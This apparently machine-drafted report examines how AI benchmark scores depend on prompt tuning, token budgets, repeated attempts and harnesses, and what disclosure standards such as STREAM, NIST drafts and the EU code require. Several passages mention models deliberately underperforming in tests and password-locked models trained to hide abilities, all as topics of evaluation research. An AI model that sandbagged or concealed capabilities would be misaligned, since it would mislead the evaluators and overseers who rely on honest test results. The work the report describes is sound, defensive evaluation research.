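Equal tuning effort removes the head start that extra tuning gives one model, but it is hard to define when testers know one model better than the other. Trying the same number of prompts on each favours the model whose score varies more with wording. Giving an automated optimizer the same number of candidate prompts for each model is probably the most even arrangement, though the optimizer usually relies on a language model, which may write prompts that suit models from its own family. Even with equal effort, a model's score can be higher than most buyers will get. If B reaches 72% only after somebody has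 tried 50 prompts, a company that writes one prompt should expect something closer to 66%.

A company that wants to swap the model in an existing product without rewriting the prompts should test the candidates with those prompts. A company building something new learns more by putting equal effort into tuning the prompts for each model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model in either case. It allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that works badly for a model reveals little about its abilities.

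Computing budgets raise the same problem. In a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models the same harness and very large token budgets on five benchmarks. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher and solved harder tasks, so giving every model the same small budget can hide part of the newer models' lead. They therefore recommend comparing models at equal budgets across a wide range of budget sizes.

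AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how the token budget affects a model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. But AISI has also capped runs at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

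Even when every model gets the same total token budget, the tester must decide how models may use it. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same number of tokens in total, and scored the short ones by pass@10. Newer models tended to gain less from the split. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, although the test had only 12 problems. Giving every model ten short attempts would therefore tend to favour the older models.

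### What an ordinary user will get

A benchmark score predicts a user's results only if the user gives the model roughly what the tester gave it and acts on the answer. In an optimized test, the tester takes care of both by putting the whole problem in the prompt, in a form that suits the model, and having a program copy out the answer.

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial at Oxford in which members of the public did these things themselves. The 1,298 online participants were selected to represent the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to identify the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to an emergency department. Some used a language model, and a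 control group used other sources.

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports on a test of GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3. When the researchers entered the medical scenarios directly, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action in just over 56% of cases. People using the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. The control group, most of whom used a search engine, identified the condition more than 40% of the time.

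The loss was about 60 points for the condition but only 12 for the action, which matters more to a patient's safety. Neither figure shows by itself that poor prompting was to blame. Suppose the model states the right condition in a share $g$ of conversations, users accept it in a share $h$ of those, and nobody finds it any other way. The success rate is then

$$g\times h.$$

A rate of 35% could mean that most conversations went wrong and users always followed the model ($g=0.35$, $h=1$). It is equally consistent with the model being nearly always right and users mostly ignoring it ($g=0.95$, $h=0.37$).

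The researchers found both problems. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones when a response contained both, and sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that people tend to give information slowly and that partial or irrelevant details easily distract chatbots. Small differences in wording also had large effects. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and was correctly advised to seek help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room.

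In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured how often each problem occurs, though on exam questions instead of medical scenarios. They gave 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, first directly and then through paid participants, who could talk to the model however they liked. To find where errors arose, they looked at questions that a model answered correctly in all 50 direct trials but that a participant using it got wrong.

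| What the model did in the conversation | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| Gave no clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

In roughly two thirds of GPT-4o's cases and three quarters of Llama's, the model never gave the answer it had reliably produced in the direct test. This usually seems to have happened because the model received a different question. In 69% of the GPT-4o failures, the participant's first real message wasn't a close restatement of the original, and many of these messages left out something essential. In the remaining cases, the model gave the right answer but the participant submitted another one. GPT-4o classified the cases, so these shares are approximate.

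If the Oxford trial followed a similar pattern, most of the gap would come from what people typed. A better prompt template can fix unclear wording, but it can't supply a symptom that the patient doesn't know is important. Lumley (2026), in *Medical chatbots*, points out that doctors, like lawyers and plumbers, learn which questions to ask non-specialists. On this view, the participant who left out the sudden onset of the headache did nothing unusual, and the chatbot failed by not asking about it. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) traces the failure to training, which teaches a model to continue text and be helpful, but not to notice what is missing.

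The trial's models date from late 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Higher scores on medical exams would not be evidence of that, because the older models already identified 95% of the conditions when given all the facts.

Direct testing can overstate or understate what users get. With GPT-4o, participants did worse than the model alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. With the weaker Llama, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%, partly because they caught some of its mistakes. As a result, the average gap between the two models shrank from 25 points in direct tests to 9 when participants went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question alone. A buyer who paid extra for GPT-4o because of the 25-point gap might be disappointed. The chatbots were still useful. Participants who first answered alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers with a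 chatbot's help and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

The least artificial direct test predicted users' results best. When Chang and colleagues sent only the question and its options and let the models answer freely, the models' scores differed from the users' by an average of 10 points. With five worked examples and an instruction to answer with a single letter, the average difference was 21 points. They also trained a language model to imitate the participants. On new questions, these simulated users' results correlated with real users' results at 0.63 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.49 for the free-answer test. For Llama, the correlation rose only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.65.

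An optimized score can still be the right one for ordinary users if the product, such as a coding assistant, does the optimizing for them. The International Network therefore advises testers to approximate the prompt format, style of interaction and difficulty that users will encounter. But a system prompt can't guarantee that users will provide the information the model needs, such as a frightened patient's stiff neck.

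### What the model could do in determined hands

Safety testers have the opposite worry, that a score will be too low. Their argument for strong elicitation has four premises:

1. Some people who want to misuse a model will refine their prompts, add tools and pay for long runs.
2. They may have years to do so, while testers often have only the weeks before a release.
3. One success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed under those conditions.
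4. Missing a dangerous ability can leave the public unprotected, while overestimating one leads to precautions that nobody needed.

Testers should therefore try at least as hard as the people they are worried about, and should treat a casual first attempt as an underestimate. The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because unnecessary precautions also have drawbacks, such as delayed releases and refusals of harmless requests. The argument is strongest when the possible harm is severe.

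The AI Security Institute lists several ways to improve a model's performance beyond what a simple query shows. Testers can use prompts that encourage planning, provide a command line or internet access, generate several responses and choose the best, place the model in an agent harness, or have several copies criticize each other. According to research the institute cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The institute also tailors its effort to particular kinds of attacker, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A test of what an amateur with a chatbot subscription could do with a model should differ from a test of what a well-funded team could do with it.

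#### Larger budgets in cyber tests

The token budget alone can make a large difference to a score. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private cyber tests with much higher limits, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI. Until recently, extra budget had seldom changed the results, because models stopped making progress early. Models released since November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

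AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. It illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or five to six points each. A decision-maker who saw only the 5% could conclude that the model was well below a danger threshold that it might cross.

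The average attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. Large budgets are expensive for testers because they have to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks. An attacker with a single goal doesn't have that expense, so a limit that makes financial sense for a tester can be far below what an attacker would spend. The two teams warn that their samples were too small for precise success rates, and that they couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from the harness's.

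More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gained when the budget rose from the top of the range that published tests typically use to a much higher cap:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Higher cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
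| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two programming benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, barely gained from a budget 600 times as large. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

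#### The elicitation duty in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. In Appendix 3.2, signatories commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and to guarding against models that deliberately underperform in tests. They can adjust, for example, harnesses, tools, prompts, further training and the amount of computation used when answering.

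It also requires signatories, at a minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and to match the model's expected use, including its likely harness and tools. The second requirement matters because a model can also cause harm in normal use, and testing it as a bare chatbot would not show what it can do inside a product.

Under Appendix 3.4, testers should have enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They should also have engineers to find the software bugs and refusals that can make a model look less capable than it is. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks. This allows for serious testing, though an attacker may have much longer after release.

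The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared eight developers against Appendix 3.2. It found such elicitation in the published material of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no mention of it for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A developer may do this work without publishing it.

#### No test proves a ceiling

Critics can correctly object that no amount of elicitation proves a model can't do something, since somebody may always find a better method. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the performance of seven models rose with more computation, and the researchers observed no plateau.

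A score that has leveled off as the token budget grows may still rise if the tokens are used differently. On HealthBench, every model's curve had flattened by 16,000 tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of answers above their pass mark rose from 50% to 78%.

But testers can make a useful decision without proving the ceiling if they know whether people with given skills, money and time are likely to succeed. A test that matches those resources is good evidence of this. Testers can also check how well their methods work. *The Elicitation Game* trains models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then tests which elicitation techniques recover it without the password. Because the hidden ability is known, testers can measure how often a technique misses it.

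The remaining uncertainty is a reason to keep a safety margin and to run new tests as methods improve. A result such as "12% with 50 million tokens, still rising" gives a decision-maker a lower bound, which is how AISI interprets unfinished curves. AISI is also working on a minimum informative budget, the point beyond which more computation no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Without some limit of this kind, the objection would imply that no model could ever count as safe enough to release.

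### Too high and too low at once

In an experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, models could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and the task counted as solved if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. As with any pass@k score, someone without an answer key can't count on either gain. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, which they consider closer to real use, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

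The same scores probably understate what a skilled team could achieve. The researchers deliberately used one simple harness for every task and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. A team with tools built for a single problem and a reliable way to check each attempt could do better.

Adjusting the published number can't fix both errors, because a lower score would understate the risk even more and a higher one would further mislead ordinary users. A developer who wants to inform both groups has to run two tests, one with typical users or a good imitation of them, and one with the strongest elicitation a plausible attacker could carry out.

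## What existing standards ask developers to disclose

The right test helps readers only if they know how the developer ran it. Since mid-2025, researchers, government institutes and the European Union have published rules or guidance on what testers should document. Nearly all of it is voluntary, and the most detailed rules cover one small area of testing.

### Who wrote the rules and whom they bind

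The most detailed standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary reporting standard written mostly by researchers at METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio, the think tank GovAI and Stanford University. Twenty-three experts, some of them at AI companies, gave comments. STREAM has 28 criteria for the reports that developers publish with their models, often called system cards. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and one point for meeting the full version. Version 1 covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields.

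STREAM grades how well a report describes a test, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report gives readers enough detail to find the flaws. Details published elsewhere don't count, because readers should find all the evidence in one document. Developers may withhold hazardous details if they share them with an independent party, such as a government institute, that vouches for them in the report.

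NIST's guidance has a much wider scope, covering anyone who tests language models or agents with automated benchmarks. NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) as a draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. It calls the practices preliminary and voluntary. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version. The International Network's July document still links to the draft, and a newer NIST request for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about a separate document on how much AI improves people's performance.

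The NIST centre responsible for both drafts was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January. By October it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its July 2026 guidance for outside testers, not for developers. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the group's first best-practice document. The guidance builds on NIST's draft and is not binding. It covers automated tests of models and refers readers elsewhere for the design of agent harnesses.

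The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to being binding because it is linked to the AI Act. Signatories must elicit a model's abilities thoroughly and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, so much of this documentation may never reach the public.

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for researchers, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). It is meant for papers in the behavioural and social sciences, not for companies' launch announcements. Its instructions, which *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces, list benchmarking of language models among the uses it covers. According to *How to use GUIDE-LLM*, researchers attach the completed form to their paper as supplementary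 material.

### Prompts, settings and harnesses

To meet STREAM's minimum standard on elicitation, developers must list the methods used in each test. They must briefly describe the prompts, name the sampling strategy (such as best-of-n), and state whether the model had tools or a scaffold. For tests of agents, they should also describe the harness, tools and environment, though naming a public harness is enough. Full credit requires much more detail, including how they designed the prompts, example prompts where possible, the temperature, and the limits on time or tokens.

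McCaslin and colleagues provide invented examples of exemplary reporting, and the one for elicitation describes a very generous procedure. The testers generate five responses per question and keep the highest-scoring one. If a question scores low at first, they try up to three more times with differently worded prompts. If each response is graded right or wrong and has an independent 30% chance of being right, the model would get credit for about 94% of the questions with up to eight attempts at each, since $1-0.7^8\approx0.94$.

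If those scores come from the answer key, the result is close to pass@8 and far from what a user would get. This is a defensible way to test for dangerous abilities, because even one success matters. But a reader who sees only "best-of-N" could easily assume that a vote or a scoring model chose the answer, and STREAM's minimum doesn't clearly require the developer to say how it was chosen.

The testers in this example also develop their prompts on a representative subset of the questions, but the example doesn't specify whether they exclude those questions from the final score. The International Network is stricter and wants testers to tune on one set of items and report results on another.

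STREAM also requires developers to state which version of the model they tested and whether it is identical to the one they released. To get full credit, developers who tested only other versions must estimate how much those versions differ in capability from the released one. A similar rule for general benchmarks would have helped readers interpret OpenAI's December 2024 score for o3 on FrontierMath, which came from a different model than the one OpenAI later sold. It would also have applied to the customized Llama 4 model in Chatbot Arena.

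The International Network recommends that testers report the reasoning effort alongside the score and justify their choice of temperature. Testers should also document whether safeguards were on and which provider hosted the model. The provider can affect the score, as Epoch AI found when it tested the same open model through different providers. Testers should keep the prompt templates, the complete logs and the exact version of the test code, since old logs can be impossible to interpret without the templates and code.

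Under the EU code, the report to the AI Office must describe how testers ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how they elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. These samples can reveal problems that a summary leaves out, such as a template that cuts off the model's answer or a grader that fails to parse it.

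GUIDE-LLM's core items include the model's identity, its settings, the text of the prompts and any system instructions. Huang and Lee (2026) provide a completed example in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*.

Checklists written for chatbots can omit the harness. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that summarize clinical evidence, includes completed checklists for two medical guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART. Neither has a dedicated item for agent harnesses or automated judges, so the paper describes its harness, tools, budgets and judge prompt in separate sections. An author who only completed the checklists could leave out the harness, even though GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99% with another.

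### Attempts and uncertainty

STREAM requires a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, even at its minimum level. It requires the number of runs and a brief justification for the choice of summary statistic only for full credit. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative statistics in most cases, because the mean describes typical behaviour and the maximum is usually the most worrying result.

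The International Network recommends running several trials per item. It asks testers to document how many they ran, state how they combined them, and give a standard error or an interval for the result.

NIST's draft also discusses repeated trials. In a comment of 31 March 2026, researchers at Princeton University objected that the draft treats the number of trials per item as an optional setting, chosen by weighing cost against uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement of any test protocol. They also recommend that testers report how much results on each task vary between runs, and that nobody present a single run as evidence of reliable performance.

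For an average score, NIST's approach is reasonable. Suppose a model averages 70% on a large pool of questions. Its chance of success varies between items with a variance of 0.15, and the average variance between attempts at the same item is 0.06. A tester who can afford 1,000 attempts could use 1,000 items once each or 200 items five times each. By the formula from Milletarì and Kundu, the standard errors are

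$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15+0.06}{1000}}\approx1.4\text{ points}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{\frac{0.15+0.06/5}{200}}\approx2.8\text{ points}.$$

Testing new items is more useful than repeating old ones, if the benchmark has any left. But the Princeton researchers are right about consistency. With one attempt per item, nobody can tell whether the model would fail the same items again, however many items there are. Repeated runs are therefore optional for a tester who reports only average accuracy, but necessary for one who claims that a model is reliable.

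#### Which uncertainty an interval describes

Even a correct confidence interval can mislead readers who don't know which uncertainty it covers. NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, a February 2026 publication on benchmark statistics that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The interval for benchmark accuracy should be narrower because it doesn't have to account for chance in which questions the benchmark contains.

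In the example with 200 items and five attempts each, the standard error for generalized accuracy is 2.8 points. For benchmark accuracy, the variance between items drops out, leaving

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06/5}{200}}\approx0.8\text{ points}.$$

The same 70% could therefore appear as "70 ± 1.5" or "70 ± 5.6", both with 95% intervals. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could truthfully announce a significant lead on those 198 questions without good evidence that its model is better at similar questions.

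One of STREAM's examples seems to use the narrower kind. In it, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The interval extends 5.2 points each way, about twice $8.2/\sqrt{10}$, so it apparently covers only variation between runs. STREAM lets developers choose any appropriate measure of uncertainty, so two reports could both meet the standard and still give intervals that readers can't compare.

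AI 800-3 also tries out generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In the simplest version, the chance $p$ that a model with ability $a$ answers a question of difficulty $d$ correctly satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a-d.$$

This method needs more assumptions than a plain average, but NIST found that it often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. It can also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid, but their results on individual questions were more consistent for the tables than for the arguments. NIST doesn't require this method, but it wants testers to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose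 its assumptions.

### The setups that readers never see

The table compares what the five documents cover.

| Document | Prompts and tuning | Attempts, aggregation and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Brief description of the prompts; for full credit, how the developer designed them and examples | Sampling strategy and a measure of uncertainty; for full credit, the number of runs |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Settings of the test protocol | Trials per item, as a choice weighed against cost; statistical analysis |
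| International Network | Prompt templates, every change and its effect, abandoned settings | Number of trials, aggregation rule and a measure of uncertainty |
| EU code of practice | How testers elicited the model's abilities | How testers ran and scored each evaluation |
| *GUIDE-LLM* | Text of the prompts and system instructions | Model settings |

None of these documents requires developers to publish how many setups they tried or what the model scored at default settings. Readers need the number of setups to estimate how much selection has inflated a score, and the default score to guess what they will get without tuning.

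The International Network comes closest to asking testers to disclose how many setups they tried. It asks them to record what they changed at each step, why they changed it, how the result moved, and which settings they discarded. The stated purpose is to let others judge whether the final protocol was a fair test of the model. This implies that someone outside the team will see the records, but a tester could follow the advice fully and still publish only the best score.

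STREAM covers ablations, which are tests that change one part of the setup to see how much it matters. Developers must report results under major safety-relevant variations, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that they ran no such tests. McCaslin and colleagues hope this will discourage cherry-picking. It may, but a developer could still try 40 variations and report only two.

Their own example also shows how a table of variations can leave the cause of a gain unclear. The invented model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% when the testers also raise the resource limits and use best-of-5. Because the last step changes two things at once, readers can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from picking the best of five answers.

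Variations in the sampling method usually don't satisfy STREAM's rule on ablations, so a developer that reports a best-of-5 score doesn't have to put the first-attempt score next to it. The EU code requires the report to the AI Office to compare scores across evaluation settings. The code doesn't name default settings, but the comparison could include them.

*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a proposal for political and social scientists, goes further. It recommends that authors summarize, in a paper's supplementary material, any significant attempts they made with other models, prompts or settings before reaching the final result. Authors would have some discretion over which attempts count as significant, and the proposal would bind only those publishing in journals that adopted it. But a developer could write such a summary in little time, because the team needs most of the information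 for tuning anyway.

Huang and Lee reported results for every prompt they used, so readers can see how much the prompt affected the scores. They used six prompts, which differed in layout and tone, to ask three language models to predict how 340 survey respondents had answered two questions about vaccines. They measured agreement with the real answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher with the changed prompt in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, and ten of the comparisons had 95% intervals for the difference that excluded zero.

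Even if no prompt made a difference, about one of the 24 comparisons would be expected to pass that test by luck. Huang and Lee therefore corrected for the number of comparisons. Seven of the ten gains still passed after a correction that limits the share of false discoveries, and five passed after a stricter one. Readers could not have made either correction if Huang and Lee had published only GPT-5.4-mini's gain of 0.18 from the best-known combination of changes.

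### What developers disclose in practice

McCaslin and colleagues tried STREAM on several real model reports, and five people scored two of them with a late draft of the standard. They were checking whether the wording was clear and whether graders would agree. The graded report at the front of their paper is a stylized example, so it doesn't show how well any company complies.

A total score under STREAM would need careful reading anyway. A report that met every applicable minimum and nothing more would get half the points, even if it didn't state the temperature, the token limit or the number of runs. Those details are among the most important for comparing two scores.

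The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers, using models from 2025. The three that described their elicitation reported attempts differently. Anthropic reported pass@5 results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long virology tasks, and OpenAI reported pass@12 for GPT-5 on hacking challenges. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests.

Google DeepMind also disclosed how it divided the time in its tests of machine-learning research, with 43 runs of 45 minutes in one arrangement and 16 runs of two hours in the other, or about 32 hours in each. Without the run lengths, 43 attempts would look like a far more generous test than 16.

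OpenAI's system card was less specific about other methods. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI applied custom training, scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" without specifying which methods it used in which evaluations. STREAM's minimum is a list of methods for each evaluation, so a chemical or biological test described only this way would probably not meet it.

The other five developers said nothing about elicitation. That is evidence of poor disclosure, but they did not necessarily break a promise, because two of the five models, Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, came out months before the EU published its code in July 2025.

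OpenAI's more recent announcement of GPT-6 Astra disclosed the harness used for one score and the extra message used for another, details of the kind that STREAM and the International Network call for. But its table of results had no error bars, so it would not meet even STREAM's minimum if the standard applied to these benchmarks.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gave the number of runs per task on Terminal-Bench-Science, which STREAM would require only for full credit. Google DeepMind stated in one sentence that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made single attempts by default. Most of the argument over Grok 3 was about how many attempts were behind its scores.

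None of these omissions broke a rule, because STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests and the guidance from NIST and the International Network is voluntary. The EU code could lead developers to disclose more about how they test for serious risks, but mainly to the AI Office. Outsiders still depend on a company to tell them how many prompts it tried before publishing a score.

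## What a score report should state, item by item

Most of what readers need would fit in two or three lines beside the score, with a page or two of detail in an appendix. Each of the nine disclosures in this table is meant to prevent one wrong conclusion.

| Disclosure | Wrong conclusion without it | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per item, and the rule that turned them into one result | Asking once will give this score | Beside the score |
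| First-attempt score, next to any multi-attempt score | The whole score comes from the model | Beside the score |
| Score at default settings | Users will get this result without any tuning | Beside the score |
| Cost or tokens per item | Two equal scores are equally good value | Beside the score |
| Uncertainty, and what it covers | A small lead is a real one | Beside the score |
| Source and conditions of every competitor's score | All the models took the same test | Beside the score |
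| Full prompt, worked examples and grading rule | The score reflects ability and not format | Appendix |
| Model version, harness and settings | The tested system is the one on sale | Appendix |
| Number of setups tried, and on which items | The winning setup will do as well on new questions | Appendix |

A disclosure belongs beside the score if readers who look no further would misjudge the score without it. The other disclosures are mainly for people who want to check or repeat the test.

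Two of the appendix items sometimes belong beside the score. If a company tested a version it doesn't release, as Meta did with Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena, the report should say so there because every reader needs to know. The number of setups tried should also appear there if the developer picked the best setup and scored it on the same items. If the score comes from held-out items, picking the luckiest setup no longer inflates it, and the number of setups can stay in the appendix.

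"Default settings" here means one attempt with a plain prompt, at the temperature and reasoning effort the model uses when a customer changes nothing. A company could raise its defaults just before a launch, but then its customers would get the higher setting too.

### What the appendix needs

A score report has to quote the prompt word for word, because a summary can leave out details that affect the score. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small open models on two simple tasks, sorting news items by topic and judging whether a film review was positive. Moving the instruction away from the text it applied to lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of model and task, by 6 to 47 points. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 75% to 28% on the news task, close to chance for four topics. On two reasoning benchmarks, the same change moved scores by at most 6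 points. A summary such as "we asked the model to name the topic" would describe both versions of the news prompt.

The grading rule matters just as much. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a fault in their own grading program, which gave credit only if the response, or its last line, began with the correct letter. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning on ARC-Challenge, the five models averaged 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A second program searched the same responses for phrases that introduce a final answer, and the average rose to 76%. Karmakar and Chatterjee could regrade the responses because they had kept them in full, and they recommend that other testers do the same.

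They also propose reporting the spread between the best and worst of a fixed set of prompt variants. On the film reviews, Phi-4-mini's spread was 8 points and Mistral-7B's was 50, a difference that would matter to anyone who can't control how users write. Spreads are comparable only if everyone uses the same variants, because adding a variant can only increase the spread or leave it unchanged. Even with four equally good prompts, chance alone would produce an average spread of about 2 points, assuming 500 questions, 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.75 between the prompts' errors.

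*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, points out that a low temperature makes runs more consistent but doesn't reduce differences between prompts. Its checklist includes every prompt wording, the sampling settings, the number of runs and the raw outputs. Published studies often omit even the simpler items. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* covers 36 studies that tested models on radiology questions or recommendations. Ten of them repeated their queries, and two addressed temperature.

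Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, first recorded which prompt details 286 papers from three leading software-engineering conferences contained. They then asked reviewers for those conferences which details a paper should contain, and used the answers to sort the details into essential, desirable and exceptional. This table gives some of the results:

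| Detail | Group | Reviewers who put it there | Papers that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Essential | 82% | 16% |
| Exact prompts | Essential | 69% | 58% |
| Reasons for the prompt's wording | Essential | 55% | 51% |
| How the researchers refined the prompts | Desirable | 52% | 45% |
| Results for several prompts | Desirable | 44% | 43% |

The 17% of reviewers who responded may care about prompts more than most reviewers do. Many of the papers date from 2024 or earlier, so practice may have improved since. Even so, the gap for model versions is too large for these two limitations to fully explain.

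Knowing how many prompts the researchers tried, and which items they used to choose between them, would help readers judge whether a benchmark score will hold up on new questions. A good reason for the prompt's wording doesn't help with that. Reviewers in the survey rated the reasons for the wording above an account of how the researchers refined it, which seems the wrong order for benchmark scores.

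This number is easy to leave out. Korn and colleagues used language models to screen papers for their own review, tested "various prompts" and kept the one that found the largest share of relevant papers. They report that their final screening found 98% of these papers, but not how many prompts they tried or whether they used separate papers for the final check. The bias from picking the best prompt is probably small when the result is so close to 100%, but readers can't estimate it.

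### An invented 84%, reported in full

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 84% on a benchmark of 400 engineering problems with numerical answers, ahead of a rival's 79%. Most readers will conclude that the model solves 84 problems in 100 and is five points better than the rival. The company could instead have published this:

> The model scored **84%** by majority vote over 16 attempts, at $1.60 per problem. With the same setup, it scored 76% in a single attempt. With default settings, it scored 71%, at $0.03 per problem. Each score is from 300 held-out problems, with a 95% margin of error of 4 to 5 points for similar problems. The rival's developer measured its 79% with a single attempt per problem, on all 400 problems and in a different harness.

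The appendix would contain the prompt, grading rule, model version and settings, along with a table that changes one thing at a time:

| Setup | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt, default effort, one attempt | 71% | $0.03 |
| Tuned prompt, default effort, one attempt | 73% | $0.03 |
| Tuned prompt, highest effort, one attempt | 76% | $0.10 |
| Tuned prompt, highest effort, vote over 16 attempts | 84% | $1.60 |

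It would also state that the company compared 30 prompts on the other 100 problems, with one attempt per problem at the highest effort. The prompts scored between 61% and 80%, with a median of 74%. The winning prompt's score fell from 80% on these problems to 76% on the held-out ones, about the drop one would expect from choosing the luckiest of 30 similar prompts on only 100 problems.

The original claim was accurate, but readers should now draw different conclusions from it. Someone who asks the model each question once at default settings should expect a score of about 71%. On single attempts, the rival leads by 79% to 76%, so the comparison no longer favours the company. That lead is small enough to be chance, and the harnesses differ, so the evidence doesn't show which model is better. A 16-attempt vote might have raised the rival's score too.

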